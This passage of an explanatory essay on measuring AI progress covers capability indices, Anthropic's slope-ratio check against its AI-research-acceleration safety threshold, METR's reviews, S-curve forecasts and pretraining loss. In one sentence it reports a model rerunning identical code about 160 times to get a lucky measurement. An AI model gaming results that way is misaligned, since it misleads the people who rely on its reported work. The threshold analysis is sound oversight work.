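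Lewis treats WeirdML somewhat like a control group. It has low discrimination and no join, so his account predicts a straight line. He also thinks the mathematics index may bend less than the ECI, which would fit its smaller change in discrimination. MATH Level 5, the mathematics index's only main test from before 2024, has 30 to 40% lower discrimination than the others. He admits that he may be seeing what he wants to see.

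Epoch AI's own explanation is that the WeirdML line is straight because the skill it tests really didn't start improving faster. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers haven't concentrated their recent reinforcement learning on that kind of work. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which makes a bend hard to detect. Both accounts fit the straight line, so WeirdML gives no reason to prefer one.

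### Checks that could separate the two accounts

A reader of Lewis's essay asked what evidence would change his mind and suggested three tests. An analyst could refit the ECI with other link functions, score each model only on benchmarks older than the model, or let a benchmark's discrimination differ between models released before it and models released after it.

Lewis replied that the speed-up would probably survive a change of link function and would shrink only mildly with older benchmarks alone. He would not count that as confirmation that the speed-up is real, but if it disappeared, he would take that as much stronger evidence against it. This asymmetry makes his position hard to refute, but he bases it on his main objection, which is that the fit gives every benchmark's curve the same shape. Changing the link function only replaces one shared shape with another. He suggested other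 checks, such as using only benchmarks with similar discrimination, or rating how much reasoning each benchmark requires and seeing whether the bend disappears after adjusting for it.

As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published any of these checks for the 2024 bend. Ho and colleagues tried the clipped line but gave no growth rate for it, so it doesn't help here. The check with older benchmarks is also difficult, because most tests from before 2024 were close to saturation by 2025 and are of little use for measuring the models whose progress is in dispute.

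GPQA Diamond is an exception. It dates from November 2023, before any reasoning model, and still separated the best models two years later. If we convert its scores to log-odds, assuming a floor of 25% and a ceiling of 100%, capability rose by about 0.7 units of 1/α a year between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4o in May 2024. It rose by about 1.9 units a year between GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026.

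The questions stayed the same, so linking different tests together can't have caused this speed-up. But this is one test with few data points, and the GPT-4 score comes from a different tester. The questions have been public since 2023, so newer models may have seen some of them in training. They also reward reasoning. Even so, the result makes it hard to believe that new tests caused the whole 2024 bend. Progress on hard science questions probably sped up. It is unclear whether progress on other skills sped up as much, and Epoch AI and Lewis hold similar views on that point.

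### Anthropic's slope ratio

In April 2026, Anthropic began using a version of the index to help judge whether AI had reached a threshold in its safety policy. The threshold is AI that can dramatically accelerate AI research, for example by doubling the pace of progress. Such AI should also make overall capability rise faster, so a steady trend would be good evidence that the threshold was still some way off. An upward bend would call for investigation but wouldn't prove that the threshold had been reached, because more staff or computing power could also cause one.

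Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on that model's abilities and safety tests, describes Anthropic's version of the method, called the AECI. The AECI covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few tests and models connect the internal results to the public ones, so AECI scores aren't comparable with ordinary ECI scores.

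To look for a speed-up, Anthropic uses only those of its models that set a new company record, each at its best setting. It fits one line to the models before a breakpoint and another to the models after it, then divides the later slope by the earlier one. It does this with the breakpoint at each of the three models before the newest. For Mythos Preview, the ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on the breakpoint.

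A range that wide is unsurprising when the later line has so few points. Suppose a company releases a model every two months and each gains 2 points, until the newest gains 6. The later slope is 3 times the earlier one if the later line starts at the model just before the newest, 2 times if it starts two models back, and 1.7 times if it starts three back. A single good model can produce a large ratio at each of these breakpoints. If the next three models gained 2 points each, all three ratios, again measured back from the newest model, would return to about 1. Anthropic acknowledges that it didn't know whether the new slope would continue.

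Anthropic also had too few hard tests to place Mythos Preview precisely on the scale. Most of its benchmarks were easier than the model's level, and when a model scores close to 100%, a couple of faulty questions can noticeably shift its position.

Anthropic ran two checks. In the first, it removed whole families of benchmarks and groups of models, and found the ratio relatively stable. In the second, a walk-forward analysis, it refitted the entire index as of each earlier release date, using only the data available then, to test whether every new model looks like a break in the trend when it is released. This is a good check, and Epoch AI's study of the 2024 bend has nothing quite like it, but the card gives no figures for it.

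Anthropic says the greatest uncertainty is the choice of benchmarks. A different but equally reasonable selection could give more or less weight to Mythos Preview's strengths. Anthropic used only the benchmarks its staff regularly track, and notes that this is also a selection. That selection may well favour the company's own models, since developers tend to track the skills they are working to improve. Removing some of the benchmarks wouldn't reveal such a bias.

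### Why Anthropic didn't credit AI

Anthropic accepted that its trend had bent upward but concluded that AI had not doubled the pace of research. Its most direct argument came from interviews in which the people behind the advances it could identify said they had no significant help from the AI models of the time. Anthropic admits that this is also the argument it can least support in public, because the details are confidential.

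It also pointed out that the ratio is backward-looking. Any AI help in building Mythos Preview came from earlier, weaker models, whereas the threshold concerns what a new model will do for its successors, which no score on release day can measure. This is true, but it concerns which models helped and gives no reason to think that AI didn't contribute to the bend.

Another argument drew on technical staff's estimates of how much more they got done with Mythos Preview than with no AI. The geometric mean was about fourfold. Anthropic calculated that this would still less than double the pace of progress, since promising ideas also need computing power to test. If the pace of progress rises with researchers' output to the power e, a fourfold gain in output multiplies the pace by 4^e, which is less than 2 only if e is below one half. However, the slope ratio compares Mythos Preview with a period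 in which staff already had AI tools, so the gain in output over that period must have been smaller than fourfold.

The most important evidence came from everyday use. Anthropic's staff had used the model extensively, and it didn't seem close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. In one example, it reran identical code about 160 times to try to get a lucky measurement.

### From April to November 2026

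Anthropic reached similar conclusions in September. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 states in its summary that the model's ability to accelerate the company's research was in line with current trends. Three weeks later, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported in its summary no sustained doubling of the pace of development that Anthropic could attribute to AI.

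METR was less sure. Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and published two reports on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The other report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), used the AECI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4. METR suggested that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier results, or that the company's models may be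 less tuned to benchmarks than others are, to explain that gap.

These figures are better evidence of a lasting change than the April ratio because they cover more models after the break, but they still depend on the choice of tests. The lowest estimate, 1.1, is barely a speed-up, and results differ between analyses by more than the statistical interval suggests.

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up and that other factors probably influenced its start in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. Outsiders can't check much of this reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

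A few days later, Anthropic changed its position on the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes two documents. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic judged that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". In an amendment to its share prospectus on 10 November, Anthropic declared that the company had met it, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner points out that these statements can both be true, since the first is about a single model and the second is about where the research is going. But this also means Anthropic didn't base its decision on a measured doubling by any current model.

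### One bend per company

A speed-up at Anthropic need not be a speed-up of the whole frontier. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts begun in 2024, argues that the 2024 bend came from OpenAI, whose models began improving faster and for a while were the frontier. Anthropic's models showed no bend that year. They caught up by roughly doubling their pace of improvement in late 2025, which was not a second speed-up of the frontier.

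The public ECI data show a broadly similar bend, so it isn't just an artifact of Anthropic's internal benchmarks. Among Claude models that set a new high for the company, a straight line through those from February 2024 to September 2025 rises by about 13 points a year. A line through those from September 2025 to June 2026 rises by about 19, a ratio of 1.4. That ratio is sensitive to the last model in the series, Claude Fable 5. Without it, the later slope falls to 16 points a year and the ratio to 1.2.

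Epoch AI's data up to 1 September 2026 show no second upward bend for the industry as a whole. The best score was still Fable 5's 162.5, from June, while the straight-line trend since 2024 had reached about 165. This gap is within the expected scatter.

nostalgebraist therefore asks why the two bends should have different causes. People put the 2024 bend down to reinforcement learning for reasoning, since AI agents were too weak at the time to help much with research. Anthropic may simply have made the same change a year later. That would explain why its slope changed once and by a similar amount. It would not rule out help from AI, which could have sustained the new pace after something else had started it, much as METR suspects.

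An index may also bend upward because of a one-off jump. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with the help of Claude Opus 5.5 and found that the data fit a large one-off gain with the Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. The difference matters for forecasts because a jump from a larger model adds points once, while a steeper slope adds more every year. Epoch AI's account of 2024 also included a jump and a steeper slope. In both cases, it takes several models after the break to tell the two effects apart.

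Some of these questions would be easier to answer with a measure that doesn't depend on a changing set of exams. Anthropic's chief science officer has published one, the company's pretraining loss, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). The paper describes it as a measure of how well a model can compress text after the first stage of training. Designers can't change its difficulty by writing harder questions, but it also misses any gains from reinforcement learning, which comes later and which Epoch AI links to the 2024 bend. Progress could therefore have sped up in 2024 even if the loss fell steadily.

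## Could the S-curves belong to the technology instead?

A benchmark's scores flatten when the test runs out of questions that models get wrong. But the technology itself can also follow S-curves. A method improves quickly at first, then approaches its limits until a better one replaces it, so real progress forms a chain of S-curves too. The two chains look alike on a chart but support different forecasts. When a method is exhausted, progress slows until someone finds a replacement, but a saturated test is no reason to expect less of the next model.

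### Envelope curves

Technology forecasters have worked with such chains since the 1960s. Robert Ayres defended the "envelope curve" method in a 1968 book chapter. Hetman explains the method in *Methods of Technological Forecasting*, a 1977 report for NATO's aerospace research group. The forecaster plots the performance of successive technologies that serve the same purpose, each of which follows an S-curve, and draws a smooth line that touches all the curves. The forecaster can then extend this line, the envelope, to predict future performance without knowing what the next technology will be.

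Hetman's example is the speed of transport since 1750. The chart runs from trains and cars through propeller planes and jets to chemical rockets, and then to nuclear rockets and interstellar craft that nobody had built. Such envelopes are often straight on a logarithmic scale, which means that overall growth is exponential even though each technology levels off.

An envelope can level off as well. The Technium, Kevin Kelly's blog, reports a calculation that if speeds kept increasing tenfold, they would reach the speed of light by 2060. Hetman expected envelopes to become S-curves in the long run, but that doesn't tell us when they will level off or at what height. Another chart in the NATO report fits an S-curve to the speed of American combat aircraft, with orbital speed (17,400 miles per hour) as the ceiling. Its formula gives nearly 10,000 miles per hour for the year 2000, but the air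 speed record is still about 2,200 miles per hour.

The usual argument for extending an envelope is inertia. In *Turning point*, Ayres (2006) recalled making this argument for economic growth, but he no longer took it for granted that growth would stay exponential until 2100. Several forces behind past growth, including gains in energy efficiency, seemed to be weakening.

### Barriers and breakthroughs

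*The Industry-Technology Life Cycle* (Ayres, 1987) gives a reason for the S-shape. A breakthrough opens a new field, where early research brings large improvements. Researchers use up the best ideas first, so each further improvement takes more work, until they reach a barrier the method can't pass.

Petrol refining is one of the few cases with figures. The first process for cracking heavy oil into petrol, in 1913, cost $92,000 to develop. Its successors of 1922, 1936 and 1942 cost $7 million, $11 million and $15 million, and improved performance by 22%, 35% and 25%. Performance did not improve after 1942.

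A final barrier is hard to recognise at the time. In 1987 Ayres wrote that progress in computer chess had slowed and that nobody was still predicting when machines would catch up with the best players. Ten years later, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

The S-shape has done poorly in at least one empirical test. Marketing researchers examined 14 technologies in four markets and found that performance typically stayed flat for long periods and then jumped, more like a staircase than a single S-curve. A later forecasting model built from these jumps and flat periods predicted better than traditional growth curves. If AI methods behave the same way, a flat stretch is weak evidence that a method has reached its limit.

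### One S-curve through METR's data

Ge, Bastani and Bastani applied the idea to time horizons in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026), a response to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Unlike a percentage score, a time horizon has no built-in maximum, so it seems a good place to look for limits in the technology.

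Ge and colleagues took the 15 models that METR counted as state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and fitted one S-curve to their horizons:

h = γσ(δ₁d + δ₂)

Here h is the time horizon, d is the release date, γ is the ceiling, and δ₁ and δ₂ set the curve's steepness and timing. The fit put the inflection point, where the time horizon measured in minutes grows fastest, at 6 June 2025. METR had placed any such point far in the future.

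A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after the fitted inflection point, with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. If the curve passes close to GPT-5, its ceiling can't be much above four and a half hours.

The curve's typical error was about 5 minutes, compared with 18 for METR's exponential. But Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in minutes, while METR minimised them in the logarithm of the horizon. When errors are squared in minutes, a 20% error on a two-hour horizon counts 14,400 times as much as one on a one-minute horizon, whereas on a logarithmic scale they count equally. The S-curve therefore depends almost entirely on the newest models, and only three of the 15 models came out after the supposed inflection. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison of errors isn't fair.

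### A base curve multiplied by a reasoning curve

Their second model separates two technologies:

h = γ₁ · b(d) · (1 + γ₂ · r(d))

The curve b stands for the base model, and r for the reasoning that developers add through further training. For models without reasoning, r is zero. Ge and colleagues multiply the two because reasoning needs a good base model and makes that model more useful. In their account, bigger models and more data drove progress until the cost became too high, and reasoning then kept the trend going.

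With S-curves for both parts, the estimated inflection points are 21 November 2024 for the base and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The combined forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then levels off.

Ge and colleagues also tried exponentials and flexible curves called splines for b and r. The typical error was 14 minutes with S-curves, 23 with splines and 54 with exponentials. This favours S-curves within their model, but they measured these errors on the same AI models they used for the fit.

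The data contain little direct evidence about the base curve. The last model that clearly had no reasoning training, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, came out a month before the curve's estimated inflection. After that, the base's share of progress must be inferred from the combined results of reasoning models.

The reasoning curve has a different problem, because its inflection lies more than six months after the last data point. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that small differences in data from the left side of a logistic curve can produce wildly different ceilings. Write the curve as

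h = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

where L is the ceiling, k the early growth rate and t₀ the inflection date. Long before t₀, this is almost exactly L·e^(k(t − t₀)). Doubling L and moving t₀ later by ln 2/k, which is one doubling time, leaves that expression unchanged. Even when the inflection is only three doublings away, the S-curve is just 11% below a pure exponential. Uncertainty in the measured horizons can easily hide a difference that small.

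A plateau is also certain in this model, because both parts are S-curves and no third technology can arrive. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that progress stops without another breakthrough. The data can affect only when the plateau comes and how high it is.

They support their account with a theorem about k technologies whose inflection points are evenly spaced:

f(x) = σ(x − α)·σ(x − 2α)·…·σ(x − kα), with α at least 2

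In this formula, α is the spacing between inflection points, not a test's discrimination. Each factor grows at a rate of about 1 well before its inflection point and hardly grows well after it. With three technologies, the growth rate of the product therefore falls from about 3 to 2, then to 1 and finally to zero.

The theorem shows that a fixed set of such technologies ends in a plateau. It doesn't explain why growth in METR's horizons sped up in 2024, since the product's growth rate can only fall. Growth can speed up in the fitted model because its reasoning factor, 1 + γ₂r, starts at 1 and adds growth only once reasoning arrives. Factors of that kind can sustain exponential growth only if new technologies keep arriving. If a new one arrived every two years and each multiplied the horizon by eight, the average doubling time would be eight months.

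### How the forecasts turned out

There was already evidence against the single S-curve when it was published in February 2026. METR had added Claude Opus 4.5 to its results on 19 December 2025, and AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) gives the model's horizon as 4 hours 50 minutes, slightly above the ceiling the curve implies. Ge and colleagues didn't include this model. Measurement error could explain one result slightly above the ceiling, but on 20 February METR added Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon was about 12 hours.

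The two-part model predicted a later plateau. METR's original trend, extended from one hour in March 2025, reaches about five hours by July 2026, and the combined curve should level off at no more than roughly twice that, or ten hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours that November, on a new set of harder tasks. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, so there was no sign of a plateau.

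METR's original exponential was also too low. Doubling every seven months from one hour in March 2025 gives about seven hours by November 2026, roughly a quarter of the reported figure. A four-month doubling time would have given 32 hours, much closer to that figure. Forecasters who expected no plateau also guessed too low. A METR staff member wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that software forecasts made on 14 January 2026 already felt "much too conservative" a month later.

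In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander ranks the S-curve forecast first in a mock hall of fame of misidentified S-curves. Forecasts that solar power's growth would slow come second, and United Nations projections that falling birth rates would level off come third. In each case, forecasters were right that the trend must end eventually but expected it to end too soon. Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, likewise finds that energy forecasts systematically underestimated the technologies most important for cutting emissions.

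Alexander says that anyone who predicts a plateau should either model its causes or fall back on Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that a poorly understood trend will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. Counting from 2019, he gets another seven years, with a 22% chance that the trend ends within two. But he also says to count from the last time the trend changed. If that was the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, the rule gives about two more years, and the chance of a change within two years rises to about 50%. Lindy's Law is too sensitive to the starting date to be much use here.

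### What the failed forecasts refute

The later results rule out a ceiling of four and a half hours on the time horizon and make a plateau from July 2026 very unlikely, but they don't refute the idea that AI methods follow S-curves. Reasoning may have a higher ceiling than Ge and colleagues estimated, or a further technology may have taken over from it. Either is compatible with an exponential trend in the total.

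That flexibility is also a weakness, because if any continued growth can be put down to a new breakthrough, no result can count against the theory. A more useful version would name the next limit and its cause in advance. *METR time horizons*, a post from early 2026, comes closer. Horizons were then growing about tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months, and the post predicted slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets. Kinniment and colleagues reported the same pace in November, so the slowdown had not arrived by then, but the forecast has until the end of 2027.

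Ge and colleagues said they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own. *Position*, the version of their paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, keeps the claim that the inflection has passed and calls for better ways to evaluate AI forecasts. They were right that several curves could fit the 2025 data, but their own curves turned out to be as fragile as the exponential forecasts.

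### Telling a technical plateau from a test ceiling

On a logistic test, the score s rises at a rate of αv·s(1 − s), where v is the speed of capability growth. This rate can approach zero in two ways. In a technical plateau, v falls to zero, so scores stop rising on every test at once, including tests on which models score 30% or 50%. At a test ceiling, s approaches 1, so scores level off only on that test.

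Giving the same models a harder test of the same skill can distinguish the two cases. Suppose both tests have α = 1, with a difficulty of 0 for the old test and 4 for the new one. The table gives the scores of two successive models.

| Case | Capability | Old test | Harder test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 4, then 4 | 98.2%, then 98.2% | 50%, then 50% |
| Test ceiling | 4, then 5 | 98.2%, then 99.3% | 50%, then 73% |

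On 200 questions, chance can easily hide the difference between the two cases on the old test, but not on the harder one.

Most of the recent flattening seems to come from test ceilings. Scores on GPQA Diamond levelled off in 2026, but scores on Humanity's Last Exam kept rising. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 scored about the same on the old version of Terminal-Bench but differently on the harder one.

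METR's chart could have shown a false plateau. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) warned in January that few of its tasks were still beyond the newest models, and in May METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The time horizon has no maximum in principle, but the longest task in a set limits how high a horizon the set can measure. If METR had kept the same tasks, its chart might well have flattened in the summer of 2026, just when Ge and colleagues' second model predicted a technical plateau. The harder tasks in the November update make it untenable to claim that the technology plateaued then.

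The check can fail if the harder test is much too hard, because every model then scores close to zero and the results look flat again. A method can also reach its limit in one skill while others keep improving, so showing a plateau in mathematics would require several mathematics tests with room for higher scores. Even if scores stopped rising on every test, the cause might be economic. According to Alexander, the air speed record has stood partly because nobody had enough economic reason to develop a faster kind of aircraft.

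Judgment is one skill that could plausibly have its own limit. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show that current models are weak at such tasks, but finding out whether progress has stalled will take results from several generations of models on the same tasks.

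## What do tests that stay fixed show?

When a test stays the same, we can track progress without joining separate curves. Such comparisons are often unavailable. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, examined 57 model cards, the reports that AI companies publish with their main models. Only about a third of a card's results on agent tasks used the same benchmark, version, subset and software set-up as the company's previous card. Still, a few measures have kept their content or their unit long enough to show a trend.

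### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real, paid freelance projects. An agent's score is the share on which its work is at least as good as a human professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced the test in October 2025, when the best agent scored 2.5%. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

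A new test's starting score or width can't explain this rise. Developers may have trained for this kind of project once the test became well known, which would raise the score more than it raised general ability. Even so, a rise of 39 points in about a year is strong evidence of a large gain at such work.

The shape of the gain still depends on the scale. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both score about 21% in Anthropic's table. The step from 2.5% to 21% is about as large as the step from 21% to 41.3% in percentage points, but more than twice as large in log-odds (2.3 units of 1/α compared with 1.0).

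The score's growth will also have to slow. The score rose more than 16-fold in about a year, and from 41.3% it can't rise even 2.5-fold without passing 100%. If the log-odds keep rising at the same pace, about 3.2 units a year, the score will be about 95% in November 2027 and almost 100% a year later. The same yearly gain in log-odds would then add 54 points in the first year and 5 in the second.

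### Pretraining loss

Pretraining, the first stage of training, teaches a language model to predict text one token at a time. The model's loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. As Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next.

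loss = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ

N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to token i. A model that gave every token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. Real text is never fully predictable, so loss has a minimum above zero and must eventually level off too.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's record of loss for 13 models since GPT-3.5 and argued that developers should adopt loss as a shared measure. OpenAI tested all the models on the same sample of its own code, which it kept out of their training data. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. These correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token. The code would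 take up about 23% less space if compressed with the third of these models than with GPT-3.5.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two connected lines to the record of loss over time. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which predict loss from model size, data and computing power, would suggest a slowdown instead.

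The ratio is so high partly because progress in the earlier period was so slow. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 lowered loss by 0.08, a drop that takes more than three and a half years on the earlier line. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, which was almost three years older.

OpenAI may have been catching up. *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem around March 2026 and benefited all at once from two years of ordinary research and unused computing power. This would produce the same bend without any help from AI or a lasting change of pace. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to the model at 0.76, loss fell by an average of 0.04 to 0.05 a year, about twice the slow rate but less than a third of the fast one. Several more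 models would show whether the steep line continues.

The measurement can also change even when the sample of text is fixed. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's chart may not correct for a change of tokenizer (the software that cuts text into tokens) between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Suppose the new tokenizer cuts the same code into 5% fewer tokens. Each token then carries more of the text and is harder to predict, so the loss of an equally good model would rise from 0.91 to 0.96. That would hide about two years of progress at the slow rate and make the later acceleration look larger than it was.

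Training data can distort the comparison too. If a company improves its data by adding more code, its models' loss on code will probably fall faster than their loss on other text. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of training recipes and data sets from 2019 to 2025. They compared the models on ten easy benchmarks rather than by loss on a fixed text, because the models had learned from different data. At their largest scale, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient.

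Some reassuring evidence on this last point comes from models whose weights anyone can download. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured loss on web pages, code and miscellaneous text, adjusted for differences between tokenizers, and found that the choice of text made little difference. OpenAI's models could still be different, and the company acknowledges that its sample is small.

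### From loss to capability

The larger difficulty is that researchers have no agreed way to convert a fall in loss into a gain in capability. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at losses of 0.68 to 0.70, according to overfeed.news. But Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

Loss also doesn't reflect the gains from later training, which can be large. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with the reasoning model o3. Their losses were about the same, but GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149, and much of that gap came from reinforcement learning. If these are ECI points, the gap is about 1.3 years of progress at the frontier trend of 16.6 points a year that Ivanov cites from Epoch AI.

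To estimate how much such gains matter, Ivanov predicted the ECI of 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, from each model's release date and the loss of its base model. Among models with the same loss, ECI rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models gained 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of the progress would have continued even if loss had not fallen. Any conversion from loss to capability would therefore go out of date within months. A very capable model can also have a terrible loss. In Ivanov's example, a model that never writes the letter Z has an infinite loss, however capable it is otherwise.

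The two kinds of measure diverged in 2026, when OpenAI's loss bent sharply but neither the ECI nor the MCI, METR's own capability measure, broke its trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR research note of 5 December, which hypothesizes that the gap arises because models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens. A model could predict each token better and still gain less than its rivals from a long chain of reasoning. Alternatively, the indices may have missed an acceleration, because the fit can account for faster improvement on new tests by giving those tests a higher α.

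The loss record is therefore good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining improved a great deal in 2026, but weak evidence of how fast overall capability improved. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, which is a narrower use.

### METR's latest time horizons

The time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time. Its unit stays the same, but the tasks used to measure it change. It rose from about one hour in March 2025 to the 27 hours that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026, which is 4.75 doublings in 20 months. That averages one doubling every 4.2 months, a little slower than the recent pace of one every 3.6 months.

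The two ends of that comparison come from different sets of tasks. According to Newsroom America, METR's November update added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and more open-ended tasks. The natural way to check such a change is to run old models on the new tasks. METR did this for 14 models when it revised its tasks in January 2026, and most of the new estimates fell within the old margins of error. That supports comparing results across the January revision, but few old models can do enough of the longest tasks to check the November update in the same way.

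Human completion times are also harder to measure on long tasks. METR normally averages the times of people who succeeded, and estimates the time where nobody did. ErnestScribbler found that including failed human attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could become 12 or 62 hours. But that is only 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months of progress at the current pace. The length of the horizon is therefore much less certain than its rapid growth.

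The constant unit doesn't make different kinds of work comparable. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with those OpenAI and Google report for work inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant factor would leave the doubling time unchanged, but Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted, which matters more for the pace of progress. Four months is a short period, and internal figures presumably also depend on which tasks staff choose to hand over. Still, it is safest to apply METR's trend only to tasks like METR's own.

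### Credit above the reference solution

A fixed test would last longer if its score had more room at the top. In a pilot experiment, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), every participant had eight hours to make the same training script run faster, using one of two AI models that METR assigned at random. People using Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the result that people using the older Claude Opus 4.6 reached in eight. The task had no pass mark for both groups to reach, and the difference between them is measured in hours. One task and two models are too few to show a trend, but METR could repeat the experiment with later models.

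Many benchmarks could keep this kind of information but discard it. One task in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work on the command line, asks an agent to speed up a slow database query. The test measures how long the new query takes, checks whether the time is below a threshold, and records only a pass or a fail. Dong and colleagues propose this score instead:

score = G × min(3, max(0, ln(J/J_base) / ln(J_ref/J_base)))

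J is the measured quantity, such as running time. J_base is its value for a simple baseline, and J_ref is its value for a strong reference solution. G is 1 if the work passes basic validity and safety checks, and 0 otherwise. The baseline scores 0, the reference scores 1, and better work can score up to 3. In this example, the baseline takes 80 seconds and the reference takes 20.

| Running time | Pass or fail at the reference | Proposed score |
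|---|---|---|
| 80 seconds | Fail | 0 |
| 40 seconds | Fail | 0.5 |
| 20 seconds | Pass | 1 |
| 5 seconds | Pass | 2 |
| 1 second | Pass | 3 |

The logarithm follows from two requirements. The score shouldn't depend on whether the time is in seconds or minutes, so it can use only the ratio x = J/J_base. The scores for successive improvements should also add up, so f(xy) = f(x) + f(y). The only continuous functions that satisfy this are multiples of the logarithm. The limit of 3 is a convention that stops one task from dominating the average.

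Dong and colleagues tested the score on ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests in which solutions can keep getting better. They split the models into those released by the end of 2025 and those released later, then counted the tiers in each group's top ten. A tier is a set of models that the benchmark can't separate statistically.

| Scoring rule | Tiers, earlier models | Tiers, later models | Earlier models with zero on every contest |
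|---|---|---|---|
| Pass at the median human's score | 1 | 1 | 9% |
| Pass at the contest winner's score | 1 | 2 | 89% |
| Pass mark tuned to earlier models | 2 | 1 | 0% |
| Proposed score | 2 | 3 | 0% |

Raising the pass mark, like switching to a harder benchmark, separates the newer models but gives almost all the older ones a score of zero, so the overlap between generations disappears. The proposed score keeps both groups on one scale because it works like a test with many pass marks per task, which gives it a low α. Dong and colleagues also used the score to link an easier and a harder half of ALE-Bench. Rerunning only three agents gave results within 1 to 3 points of the accuracy obtained by rerunning every old model.

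They then reran 13 Terminal-Bench tasks with four models and printed the quantities that the tests normally discard. On a task about optimising an investment portfolio, three models passed equally often, but Claude Opus 5 made the program 10.9 times as fast, while the other two made it only 1.3 times as fast.

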